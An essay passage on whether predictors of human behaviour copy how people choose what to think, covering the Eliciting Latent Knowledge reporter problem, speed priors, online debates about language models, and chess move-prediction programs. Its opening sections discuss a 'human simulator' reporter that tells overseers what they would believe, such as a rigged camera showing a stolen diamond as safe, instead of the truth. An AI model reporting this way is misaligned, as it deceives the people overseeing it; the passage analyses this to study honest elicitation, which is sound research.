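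Christiano and colleagues found this idea more promising than the others they had considered, but they did not think it solved the problem. The training questions might all be easy enough for the simulator. Very hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, would not help either, because both reporters would fail to answer them. The designers would need questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from what the video model has already computed. Translation would also have to save more time than any other way of speeding up the simulator.

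The simulator may also be able to reuse some work. A video model that forecasts scenes with people in them needs to know a good deal about how people behave, and Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained together with the model would almost inevitably draw on this knowledge. A predictor of people could save effort in the same way, but knowing how a judge thinks in general is not enough to answer the question the judge is facing.

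### When better thinking makes a worse forecast

The human simulator at first copied how the judge draws conclusions. Christiano and colleagues revised it after considering a different source of labels, a person who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator then labels the recording, since they know what they did.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and attacks through number 9. An observer watching the same events thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The selection of thoughts matters here because the observer could have understood the attack but never thought of number 9.

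A simulator that copies the observer gets the operator's label wrong. But it doesn't have to copy the observer's search. It can keep the human model of the world and do the best inference in it that it can afford, which here means checking all 100 weaknesses. Such a simulator misses the attack only if the video model has missed it as well, and then the direct translator misses it too. The new labels therefore still fail to separate the translator from the simulator. (The two come apart later, if an AI system attacks the camera through some fact of physics that no human model contains.)

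For someone who wants to forecast what people will answer, the revision has a drawback. Take 100 attacks, one through each weakness, and suppose the observer thinks of three weaknesses at random each time. The observer notices about three of the attacks. Four simple programs would then compare as follows:

| What the program does | Agrees with the observer | Agrees with the operator |
|---|---|---|
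| Checks all 100 weaknesses | 3 times in 100 | 100 times in 100 |
| Checks the same three as the observer | 100 | 3 |
| Checks three weaknesses of its own, at random | about 94 | 3 |
| Always answers that nobody tampered | 97 | 0 |

The program that is best at finding weaknesses is the worst at predicting the observer, because it finds ones the observer overlooks. A program that checks only the three weaknesses the observer will think of predicts the observer perfectly. One that checks three without knowing which ones the observer will think of does slightly worse than one that checks none. Imitating how much a person thinks is therefore of little use here without also predicting what they will think about.

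Better inference is therefore a poor way to predict a person when it reaches conclusions the person would miss, but it does no harm when the person would reach the right answer anyway. Christiano and colleagues point out that any systematic mistake in the labels rewards a reporter that copies the mistake. They want honest answers, so they suggest ways to prevent this, such as penalising an answer only if a person would confidently prefer another one, and asking an AI system to point out how a judge might be wrong. They estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, it can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. A system meant to predict the judge, however, has to reproduce the judge's mistakes, because they are part of what it forecasts.

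### Knowing the answer before the events

A program can sometimes predict a judge's mistake without repeating the thinking behind it. Christiano and colleagues found such a case when they considered penalising a reporter for all the computation behind its answer, including the video model's share. Under this penalty, the best reporter reads the video model's results one at a time and stops when further computation is no longer worth the penalty.

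Eliciting Latent Knowledge gives an example in which a skilled robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The video model may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that a person watching will believe the diamond is safe, so the reporter can answer at once.

The designers of an honest reporter would consider this answer a failure, because the diamond may be gone. But it correctly predicts what the judge will say, and it takes little computation. The program does not have to work out which parts of the picture the judge will look at, in what order, or which doubts they will consider and dismiss. It only has to determine that none of this could lead the judge to the truth.

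### A multiplication and a four-step plan

Two small calculations show more exactly when a predictor can do without a person's selection of thoughts.

One person calculates 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Another subtracts 17 from 17 × 25 = 425. Both get 408. A predictor can multiply the numbers directly, and otherwise needs only an estimate of how often the person makes mistakes in problems like this. If their past record suggests 5%, it forecasts 408 with 95% confidence, whichever method the person uses.

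Knowing the route could improve at most the other 5% of forecasts, by sometimes letting a predictor name the wrong answer in advance. Someone who adds 340 and 68 may forget to carry and answer 308. Someone who subtracts 17 from 425 may take the smaller digit from the larger in each column and answer 412.

Now take a person who plans four steps ahead and examines only two of the 30 options at each step. They consider 2^4 = 16 lines out of 30^4 = 810,000. To follow the person, a predictor has to find the two options they would consider in each position. The person chooses two options in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 positions, so quickly scoring all 30 options in each takes 450 scores. Adding the 16 lines brings the total to 466 small steps, less than a thousandth of the work of a full search.

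The full search also gives worse forecasts. Suppose the person's two options at each of the four steps include the one on the best line 90% of the time, and the person picks the best line whenever they have seen it. They find it with probability 0.9^4, or 66%. A predictor that searches everything always forecasts the best line, so it is wrong the other 34% of the time.

Following the person is harder than these figures suggest, because the predictor must choose nearly the same options. If it picks the same two options as the person 95% of the time in each position, it gets all 15 selections right only 46% of the time. Many, but not all, of the mismatches would leave the final choice unchanged. There may also be an easier way to forecast what the person does next. If, for example, their first step is the option that looks best at a glance in 75% of cases, a predictor could score only the 30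 first steps and forecast that step correctly 75% of the time.

Copying a person's selection of thoughts pays, then, when the answer depends on the selection and no cheaper summary predicts the answer well enough. One can write this in the same form as the value of computation:

gain from copying = value of a correct forecast × (accuracy with copying − accuracy of the cheaper summary) − cost of the extra steps

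If a correct forecast is worth 100 units, raising accuracy from 75% to 85% by copying is worth 10 units per forecast. Copying takes 436 more steps than scoring the first options. At 0.01 units per step, the extra steps total 4.36 units and copying is worthwhile, but at 0.05 units per step they total 21.8 units and the quick score is the better choice.

The condition does not depend directly on how long the person thinks. Someone might spend two weeks working out by hand whether a large number is prime, and a computer could forecast the answer in a fraction of a second. Someone else might spend two weeks planning a journey and choose a route that depends on which towns they happened to read about first. The choice of what to predict also matters. Predicting whether a mathematician will prove a theorem may require only the theorem's difficulty and the mathematician's record, but predicting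 which approach they will try on the second morning probably requires some information about how they choose what to try.

The condition also leaves open whether the summaries are good enough in practice. Chess is one place to test this, because some programs that predict human moves search ahead and others don't.

It may be difficult to tell from a predictor's internals whether it copies anyone's steps. In the Alignment Research Center's contest, some people proposed detecting a human simulator by its resemblance to another program that predicts human behaviour. The organisers replied that a simulator could be scrambled to obscure how it reaches its answers without changing them. If simulating the judge is much simpler and faster than translating, even the scrambled program could be simpler and faster than a translator. A predictor may therefore model human thought without resembling such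 a model, which is one reason researchers can disagree about what language models do when they continue human text.

### A preference for programs that compute less

Training a neural network selects one of the many programs that fit the data, and the people training it do not directly choose which one. A speed prior favors the programs that fit the data with less computation. If the fastest way to predict a person is to copy how they choose what to think about next, a speed prior might lead training to a program that does so.

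The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubts that speed is a good guide. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he argues that a strong enough preference for speed leads to a table that stores an answer for every training example and is useless for new questions. To avoid this, the preference must also favor programs with short descriptions. But a faster program may have a longer description than a slower one, and then it isn't clear which one the combined preference would favor. This brings back the original difficulty for the direct translator, because its description must include how each human concept appears in the video model and could be much longer than a description of the judge.

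The four-step plan can illustrate the problem. Suppose the person happened to find the best line in all of a million training examples, so that a full search, a copy of the person's selection and a table all fit the data. Suppose the search takes 1,000 bits to describe and the copy takes 5,000, because it has to include the person's way of scoring options. The table takes 5 bits per example, or 5 million. Each program's total is its length plus its number of steps times a weight, and the lowest total wins:

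| Program | Length in bits | Steps per forecast | Total at weight 0.001 | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 1,000 | 810,000 | 1,810 | 811,000 | 16.2 billion |
| Copy of the person's selection | 5,000 | 466 | about 5,000 | 5,466 | about 9.3 million |
| Table of answers | 5 million | 1 | about 5 million | about 5 million | about 5.02 million |

The full search wins at low weights, the table wins at high weights, and the copy wins over a wide range in between. That range is wide only because of the lengths chosen here. If describing how the person scores options took 10 million bits, the copy would never win. Hubinger makes the general point that knowing a suitable speed prior exists helps little if nobody knows how to find the right weight.

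He suggests a possible reply, which is to measure a program by the number of logic gates in a circuit that carries it out. This number reflects both how much the circuit computes and how long its description is, so there is no need to choose how to weigh one against the other. However, he sees no particular reason to think the resulting balance is right or wrong.

Commenters on the essay disputed the point about tables. If speed means the depth of a circuit, which is the longest chain of gates between input and output, a table is not always fastest. A table's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a table with a million entries needs about 20 layers. A circuit that checks whether a number is even only needs the last binary digit. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks need more depth than a table does. That seems right for a four-step plan, but perhaps less so for a person's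 quick first response, which may take very few steps.

A fast program may generalise badly even if it doesn't store every answer. Hubinger describes balls bouncing around in a box that collide mostly with their near neighbours during training. The fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbours and fails once the balls mix. A predictor of people could fail in the same way. If a traveller always considered the two nearest towns during training, the fastest program would check only those, and would go wrong when a festival made a distant town attractive. The reply is that more varied training data would include such cases, and that the simplest program that fits the data is itself impossible to find in practice.

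There is also some experimental evidence against favoring speed. As researchers make neural networks larger, performance on new data can get worse around the size at which the network first fits its training data perfectly, and then improve again. Hubinger notes that choosing the smallest network that fits the data would select one of about this size. But a network can be small because it is narrow or because it has few layers, and the number of layers determines the number of serial steps. He adds that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a strong preference for few layers need not hurt performance. One commenter also objected that the experiments vary width, which hardly changes how fast a network runs.

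A preference for fast programs may suit predicting people better than predicting physics. The basic laws of physics are short to write down but very slow to simulate, so a preference for short descriptions fits them well. Hubinger points out that brains have a large memory but carry out serial steps slowly, which makes stored responses easy for them and long calculations hard. He suggests that anything that evolved to save energy may be easier to model with fast programs. This agrees with the shallow-control claim, but it is an argument from how brains are built, and it does not show that the fastest program that predicts a person makes the same selections as the person.

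## The dispute over whether text predictors copy human thinking

A language model starts out as a predictor of human writing. In the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of one). The word that actually follows then adds a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −log₂(probability assigned to that word)

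A word to which the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss, one given 50% adds 1 bit, and one given 1% adds about 6.6 bits. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model arrives at them, so the formula leaves open whether a model that predicts people well has to think as they do. Several AI safety researchers argued about this online in 2022 and 2023.

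### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023. GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models. He argued that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, as some people thought it did.

Yudkowsky imagines a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. A writer can pick 101 and 103, multiply them and write 10,403 first. A predictor that has seen only 10,403 must factor it to predict 101. This is easy for small numbers. When the primes have many hundreds of digits, the writer still needs only one multiplication, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky's other example uses a hash function, which quickly turns any text into a short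 code that is practically impossible to turn back. Anyone can publish a code followed by the text it came from, but a model would have to reverse the function to predict the text from the code.

Both examples depend on the order of the words. If the primes came first, the predictor could multiply them. News reports have the same feature, since the reporter knows what happened that day and the predictor has to guess.

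One commenter thought that a model trained only on human chess games would only learn to play human chess. Tom Shlomi replied that some records name the winner before the moves, so a good enough predictor might play better than any human if the text began by saying that White wins. That seems too optimistic for a single move. Suppose people playing White find a brilliant move 1% of the time and win 90% of the games in which they play it, while the usual move wins 50%. Among games that White won, the brilliant move appears only 1.8% of the time, so a perfect predictor of these games would still mostly predict the usual move.

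Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours on some texts, such as the lyrics for a rap battle, which the model has to predict at once. He loosely estimates that GPT-4 has 200 serial steps for each word. If each of a person's 1,800 thoughts in an hour depends on the one before, a single forward pass is too short to repeat them in order. The words already on the page help, because they show part of what the writer worked out. The model must work out the rest in fewer steps than the writer took, or its loss will be higher. This is a good argument against step-by-step copying within one forward pass, though it doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps.

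Another of his examples concerns mistakes. Someone who knows you well may foresee which errors you will make, and could reproduce them while playing you on stage, without being prone to them herself. If you forget to carry when adding 340 and 68, a predictor can forecast your answer of 308 and also work out that the correct answer is 408.

### What a perfect predictor tells us about a trained one

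None of the main participants disputes that a perfect text predictor would have to do things no human can do. A model that has reached human ability can therefore still lower its loss by becoming more capable, but training won't necessarily find a way to do so. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, compares this with people who try to predict winning lottery numbers. They would gain a great deal by succeeding, but we can infer almost nothing from that about what they can do.

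Paul Christiano, who co-wrote Eliciting Latent Knowledge, made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the message and picks at random wins a third of the time. If a trained program also wins a third of its games, we can't infer anything about its abilities from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano thought that matching GPT-4's loss at predicting text was probably much easier than matching people at what people do.

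In the game, a program that has half learned to break the encryption wins no more often than before, so it gets no reward for its progress. But in text prediction, a model that understands a subject slightly better usually scores slightly better too. Christiano's example shows that the difficulty of a perfect score is a poor measure of a model, but it does not show that models will stop improving near the human level.

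Yudkowsky ended his essay by claiming that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as humans do, because predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human. His examples support this claim less well than they support the claim that the task sets no ceiling on a model's ability. A task can be harder overall and still include many parts for which the human method is the best one available. To predict the next line of a long division, for instance, a model can hardly do better than carry out the division. Kulveit objected that human brains also predict their sensory input, a task with no upper limit either, so he looked for the difference between humans and GPTs in their data and their limits. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant to refute the idea that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote the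 text, and his critics agreed with him on that point.

### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

In his reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano accepts that GPT is best seen as a predictor and that people should expect it to think in very unhuman ways. He then asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. The training task doesn't settle this question.

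A model predicting the next sentence of a news story about a strike might work out how strikes usually end and base its prediction on that. Here the thinking comes first and serves the prediction. The model might instead predict what an analyst considering the strike would write about how long the union's money will last, whether the government has stepped in, and how the last strike ended. If these predicted thoughts lead to a good forecast, they do so for the same reasons the analyst's own thoughts would.

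The second way matters most for the choice of what to think about. The analyst picked three considerations out of many, and a model that predicts the analyst's notes reproduces that selection along with the thoughts. Its training texts are full of selections people already made, so it doesn't need to work out which considerations are worth the effort.

Christiano proposed a test in which a model predicts the outcome of a news story directly and, separately, predicts a person thinking step by step about what will happen next. If the second method gives smarter answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He thought in 2023 that each method was smarter in some ways. Direct prediction draws on knowledge the model has picked up from its data that no person has. But he expected imitating human steps to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important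 work.

One weakness of the test is that writing out steps also gives the model more computation. Suppose it forecasts 60% of outcomes correctly when asked directly and 70% after predicting an analyst's thoughts. The improvement might come from the analyst's choice of considerations or just from the extra computation. It would help to add a third condition in which the model writes equally long notes on considerations drawn at random from a list. If it then gets 62% right, at most two of the ten points come from the extra computation, and most of the rest comes from what the notes were about. The stories should also be newer than the training data, or the model may just reproduce endings it was trained on.

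A poor result for the written thoughts would be harder to interpret, because an analyst can be wrong. A model that predicts the analyst well will arrive at the same wrong answer, which could make the model look less smart.

Christiano also conceded that the answer is clear for a near-perfect predictor. It would have to be smart to predict people, and following their steps would give it only a tiny amount of extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before predictors became that good, so he thought only evidence could settle how much of the ability of the first models that matter comes from copying.

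### Which mistakes are worth copying

Kulveit replies that people and language models both have to allocate limited computation to reduce their prediction errors, which he calls a problem of cognitive economy. The aspects of human thinking that a predictor copies then depend on how much computation copying them saves.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a person who makes up nonsense words, the last of which is "mongo". He imagines a mind that could assign this word a probability of 20% before hearing it. Kulveit thinks such a mind is so far beyond anything realistic that it misleads our intuitions, and that a smart but limited system wouldn't put much effort into predicting such words. If these words are rare, predicting them better barely lowers a model's average loss. Suppose a model normally gives one of them a probability of one in a million. Raising this to 20% lowers the loss on that word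 by 17.6 bits, but if only one word in a million is of this kind, the average loss falls by less than 0.00002 bits. Now suppose one word in a thousand depends on a common mistake, and the model can raise the probability it gives that word from 50% to 90%. The average loss then falls by more than 0.0008 bits, nearly fifty times as much.

Kulveit argues that the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to emulate the process that produces them. For example, someone who never carries when adding gets 308 for 340 + 68, and 533 instead of 643 for 375 + 268. A program can predict both answers by adding each column and ignoring the carries, which is less work than adding correctly. A program that first finds the correct sum must then identify and subtract the dropped carries, which are 10 and 100 in the second sum. Both programs always predict the person's answer, but the one that copies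 the person's method is shorter and faster.

But if a person occasionally forgets to carry, with no pattern, a program that also dropped carries at random would usually get different sums wrong. Like the program that checked three of the camera's weaknesses at random, it would predict the person's answers less accurately than one that didn't try to copy the lapses.

Kulveit expects limits of this kind to make a model think like a person in some cases and predict the person in a very unhuman way in others, so his argument doesn't favour copying in general. The training data also doesn't mark which words matter to people. Another commenter noted that readers of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi care about which country Nairobi is in, but the word "rainy" counts towards the loss as well. Much of what a model copies may therefore be style and spelling rather than reasoning.

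### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares. It describes an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She may develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but she doesn't get drunk. Getting drunk would make her predictions worse because she would start to mix up the customers.

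People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. According to the supplement, this works because all human brains share the same basic structure, so one can serve as a template for another. A language model lacks this shortcut because it starts out unlike any human and has to learn to predict many different people.

The supplement adds that efficient reasoning about a complicated, uncertain event doesn't usually resemble a detailed simulation of it, because the reasoner has to keep track of many possibilities. This is a serious argument against copying. Each simulation of a traveller ends with them taking either the train or the bus, but the predictor needs a probability for each. If the real chance of taking the train is 30%, a program that ran 100 simulations would typically be off by four or five percentage points, and would use a hundred times as much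 computation as a single run. The argument is weaker when a model writes text, because it picks one word at a time and only has to produce one plausible continuation.

Drunkenness is a convenient example because it makes thinking worse. An actress predicting how a mathematician will continue a proof does better if she can follow the proof, and she may have to go through many of the same steps. The supplement accepts that simulation is sometimes the most effective method in practice, and denies only that it usually turns the predictor into what it predicts. Kulveit could agree, since a program that drops carries to forecast one person's sums can still add correctly for everyone else. The two positions differ mainly over how often copying is the most efficient method.

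*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue, also uses the comparison with an actress, but in a separate argument about safety. One character uses it to argue against plans to make AI safe by having it imitate humans, and the other is not convinced. Both accept that a model that writes like a human isn't human. Whether a model selects its thoughts as a person does is a narrower question, because a system could select thoughts the same way without sharing the person's feelings or aims.

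### Learning about brains from the rest of the world

Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in 2022, in a discussion about training AI systems to imitate human thoughts. A system can imitate people as a result of optimisation (searching for whatever best serves some goal), by working out how to match them as closely as possible. It can also optimise as a result of imitation, because the people it copies were solving problems. He expected real systems to be a mixture and agreed that the first kind would dominate in the limit, so the disagreement was about when that would happen.

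The language models of that time seemed to him to be the second kind. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them a text they could predict only by solving the problem. He proposed counting each more capable model of this kind as weak evidence that the change would come later.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, gave an argument for an earlier change. She assumes that training works roughly like Bayesian inference with a preference for short programs, among those that fit within the available computation. As networks grow, they come closer to having room for a good model of a brain, but such a model needs a very long description, so the preference counts heavily against it. Brains are complicated but not random, so a more sophisticated program could shorten the description by inferring some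 of their properties from how they evolved.

Suppose a direct description of how a person selects and carries out thoughts takes 1,000,000 bits. Another program takes 300,000 bits and can infer half of that description from its knowledge of the world, so only the other 500,000 bits must be added. The total is 800,000 bits, less than the direct description, so Kosoy's assumed preference for shorter programs would favour the second program.

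Another participant objected that this ignores computing time. Few of the many simple ways to turn computation into good answers are fast. In the example, the second program must infer half a million bits about the person every time it makes a forecast, while the direct copy already contains them. The program could store what it has inferred, but it would then be 300,000 + 500,000 + 500,000 = 1,300,000 bits long, which is longer than the copy. The participant considered a speed prior a better guide than a preference for short programs when a network makes forecasts with far less computation than its training used.

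Kosoy answered that the extra reasoning would probably add little to the already considerable work of imitating a brain, and that only an extreme penalty on computation would rule it out. A third participant pointed out that ordinary training doesn't directly reward speed. A program has to fit into the network's fixed number of layers, and among programs that fit, training tends to favour those that use fewer connections. If that is right, the objection holds only if inferring facts about brains takes more serial steps than the network has, and nobody in the exchange estimated how many it would take.

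The preference for short programs may also matter less than the example suggests. A difference of 200,000 bits, spread over a trillion words of training text, is 0.0000002 bits per word. If either program predicts people better by more than that, this advantage outweighs the difference in length. And since the text is direct evidence of how people think, it is unclear how much the history of evolution would add.

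Kosoy also expects the more sophisticated program to be an agent with goals of its own, because in her theories good reasoning about the world can't be fully separated from choosing actions. This claim is important for safety, but the question of whether text predictors copy human thinking doesn't depend on it.

One reader restated her argument with an example closer to planning. A model might learn that people sometimes reason by deduction, sometimes by analogy and sometimes by searching their visual memory, and then search for the strategy that best fits the context. This would be simpler than understanding the evolution and upbringing that led the person to choose that strategy. The model would carry out the same kind of object-level steps as the person but choose among them by its own search. Evidence that a model reproduces people's steps is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it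 also reproduces their meta-level control.

### What each side should expect to see

None of these arguments determines how a particular model works, but they lead to different expectations:

| Whose view | What the view leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Models foresee people's mistakes without making them in their own work, and their internal steps differ from a person's | Models that learn to predict a kind of mistake keep making it when asked for the right answer |
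| Christiano | Predicting a person's steps improves answers more than other text of the same length, even as models get better | Direct answers catch up, or notes on random considerations work as well |
| Kulveit | Models carry systematic mistakes over to new problems, and leave random ones unpredicted | Models forecast systematic mistakes only in cases like those in the training data |
| Kosoy | Models switch to working out how to imitate people before they master tasks that require inferring facts about brains from the wider world | Models master such tasks and still get their ability by copying human steps |

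Kosoy's expectation is the hardest to check because she could not name a concrete task that would show that the change had happened. In 2022, she found it quite believable that language models had not reached that point.

A model can also meet both Yudkowsky's and Kulveit's expectations. Researchers could train one on thousands of sums by the person who never carries, along with correct sums by other people, and then give it longer numbers than any in the training data. If it predicts the first person's answers by dropping every carry, it has learned the process behind the mistake. If it also adds correctly when asked for the true sum, it has learned that process without becoming prone to the mistake.

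Christiano's test has become harder to run since 2023. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book notes that developers now also train models to get correct answers to problems. This rewards steps that work, whether or not a person would take them. If such a model does better after writing out its thoughts, the improvement may come from this later training rather than from predicting people. A fair test needs a model trained only to predict text, and it should examine the model's choice of steps separately from the conclusions it draws from them. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports that written reasoning makes models' inferences more human-like, but that models still differ from people in which information they gather.

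## Programs that predict human chess moves, with and without search

To test fairly whether copying a person's steps helps a predictor, researchers need a system that has learned only to predict people, with steps they can add or remove. Several chess programs come close, because they learn only to predict the move a person will play, and researchers can add a search that tries out lines of play before the program answers. Researchers can then compare the program's predictions with and without the search on the same human moves.

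### Scoring the forecasts

The usual score is move-matching accuracy. Researchers give the program a position from a real game, usually with the players' ratings, and count how often its top prediction matches the move the person played. They often leave out the opening, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which can be close to random.

No program can predict human moves with 100% accuracy. Suppose that 60% of players with a certain rating take a pawn in some position, 30% castle and 10% do something else. A program given only the position and the rating does best by always predicting the capture, and it will be right 60% of the time. It can do better only with information that separates the players who capture from those who castle. Nobody knows the exact limit, because most positions after the opening occur only once.

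In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) found that every program they tested predicted human moves more accurately in positions where one move was much stronger than the rest, such as when a player has to recapture a piece.

Accuracy depends only on the program's first choice. Some researchers also report the loss, the penalty that language models receive in training. The loss depends on the probability the program gave to the move the person played. A program that raises this probability from 20% to 35% lowers its loss even if another move is still its first choice.

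### One network for each rating band

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's program, Maia, uses the network design of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They trained nine copies of the network on human games from Lichess, where the average rating was about 1500. Each copy learned from 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. Maia receives the position and the last six moves by each player, and gives a probability to every possible move in a single forward pass.

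Stockfish, tested at search depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The best of several versions of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matched 46%. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to 52.9%, and was lowest when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from.

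For players of almost every rating, Stockfish predicted moves best when it searched deepest, although at that depth it plays far better than they do. Weak players may look only a short way ahead, but limiting how far a program searches doesn't make it choose like a person with little time to think. One likely reason is that a shallow Stockfish search still includes moves that a person would never consider.

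McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also added search to Maia itself. In each rollout, the program follows one line of play from the current position, guided by the network, and evaluates the position at the end. Ten rollouts lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference. This result alone suggests that a predictor of people shouldn't search.

### Better networks and more context

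*Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that replaced the nine and adjusts its predictions to both players' ratings. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia-3, the latest in the series, on 884,049 positions from games with a few minutes per player. The largest version, with 79 million parameters (adjustable numbers), predicted 57.1% of the moves without search. Maia-2 predicted 52.0% of the same moves and the original Maia 51.6%. A version of Maia-3 with only 5 million parameters reached 55.4%.

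All of these networks that receive recent moves predict better with them. Recent moves raised the original Maia's accuracy by about 3 points. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 improved substantially when it also received the seven previous positions, but that giving it 31 brought no significant further improvement. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) measured the effects of recent moves and the clock on a small network trained on slower games. With only the position and ratings, the network predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock and time format raised it to 55.2%.

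Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since Maia-2 also sees only the position and ratings and has a reported score of 53.3% on its own test set. Otter's 55.2% is not comparable with Maia-3's 57.1%, because Otter's test includes openings and uses slower games.

A network could infer something about what a player is thinking about from recent moves. Someone who has just moved two pieces towards the enemy king will probably look at attacking moves next. A network could learn to forecast those moves directly from the earlier ones, without reproducing the player's thinking. This would be one example of a summary that takes less computation than copying a person's thoughts and can make copying them unnecessary. But in Otter, the clock and recent moves together helped most in each player's first five moves, where they added 12.6 points and probably reveal which opening the player has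 memorised. They still added 6.5 points in the middle of the game.

Mistakes are harder to forecast. Suppose 70% of players find the one safe move in a position, while the other 30% are split among a dozen mistakes. The best single forecast is the safe move, so the program misses every mistake. Kumar S reports that Otter underpredicts blunders for a similar reason, because training rewards the most common move and any particular blunder is rare. Even so, the original Maia predicted blunders better than Leela in almost all cases, so imitating people captures some of their errors.

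### Search that keeps to human habits

A year after the first Maia results, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added search to the same networks and found that it improved their predictions of human moves (*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*). They attribute the difference from the earlier experiment to its search settings, which were those of a standard engine. Jacob and colleagues instead varied how easily the search could override the network.

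At each position in a rollout, their program follows the move with the highest

score = value found so far + c × network's probability × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

where a visit is an earlier rollout that tried the move. The last part of the sum is large for moves that people often play and that the search has hardly examined. The network's quick response therefore decides where the search looks first, and the values it finds gradually take over. If c is large, the search stays close to the moves people usually make.

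A search of this kind approximately maximises

average value of the moves chosen − λ × Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the network gives to a move before the search and q is the probability after it. The researchers call the network's original probabilities the anchor policy, and the sum measures how far the program has departed from it. It grows very large if the program gives almost no probability to a move that people often play. λ sets the size of the penalty and increases with c.

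The smaller λ is, the more the search result changes the network's forecast. Suppose the network predicts that 70% of players will take a pawn and 30% will castle, and the search finds that the capture wins 50% of games and castling wins 60%. The program then raises the probability of castling from 30% to 32% when λ is 1, to 55% when λ is 0.1, and to 93% when λ is 0.01.

Jacob and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per position at several values of c. The percentages of moves predicted correctly were:

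| Players' rating | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

Search improved predictions more for stronger players, by up to 1.1 points for those rated 1900 but only 0.2 for those rated 1100. The best setting for stronger players also gave search more influence. When search could depart too far from human habits, predictions were worse than with no search. In the board game Go, search raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%.

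Search had a much larger effect on playing strength. With suitable settings, the program with search won more than 85% of its games against the same network without search. This is compatible with a gain of about one point in accuracy, because avoiding one or two blunders can decide a game while changing only a few of its moves.

Jacob and colleagues say their results fit the idea that stronger players plan more deeply, so modelling planning helps more in predicting their moves. But the search may also have corrected a weakness in the networks. The Maia network trained on 1900-rated players plays clearly worse than they do, so anything that improved its play might bring its moves closer to theirs, whether or not it resembled their planning. In the strategy game Diplomacy, where players move at the same time, a related method increased the imitation network's score by a factor of 1.4 but predicted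 people's moves no better.

### Searching for as long as a person would think

Fifty rollouts for every position is an unnatural rule for a program that is meant to resemble people, who play some moves in under a second and think for much longer about others. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, a network trained on human games to predict the next move, the time a player will take over it and the result of the game. The designers used the predicted time to decide how much Allie searches:

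number of rollouts = c × predicted thinking time, rounded down

This c is a different constant, which the designers chose. At ten rollouts per second, a move that a player would make in half a second gets five rollouts, and one that would take 12 seconds gets 120.

Allie thus copies part of a person's meta-level control, the decision about when to stop thinking. Players tend to think longer where thinking is more useful, so Allie searches more in those positions without having to calculate what a search is worth. It doesn't copy the player's choice of which moves to think about, because its network and search rule determine which moves it searches.

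Allie's designers added search to improve its choice of moves, and it did little for prediction. On the same 884,049 positions that Monroe and colleagues used for Maia-3, Allie predicted 55.7% of moves without search and 55.9% with it, with a margin of about 0.1 points on each figure. Maia-3 used no search and had less than a quarter of Allie's 355 million parameters, yet it predicted more moves correctly than Allie did with or without search. These figures don't separate the effect of human timing from the effect of searching more. Separating them would require a test that gives Allie the same total number of rollouts but divides them evenly among positions.

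### Inferring how much a player thinks

Allie needs records of how long people took to move. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) use only a person's choices to infer how much that person thinks.

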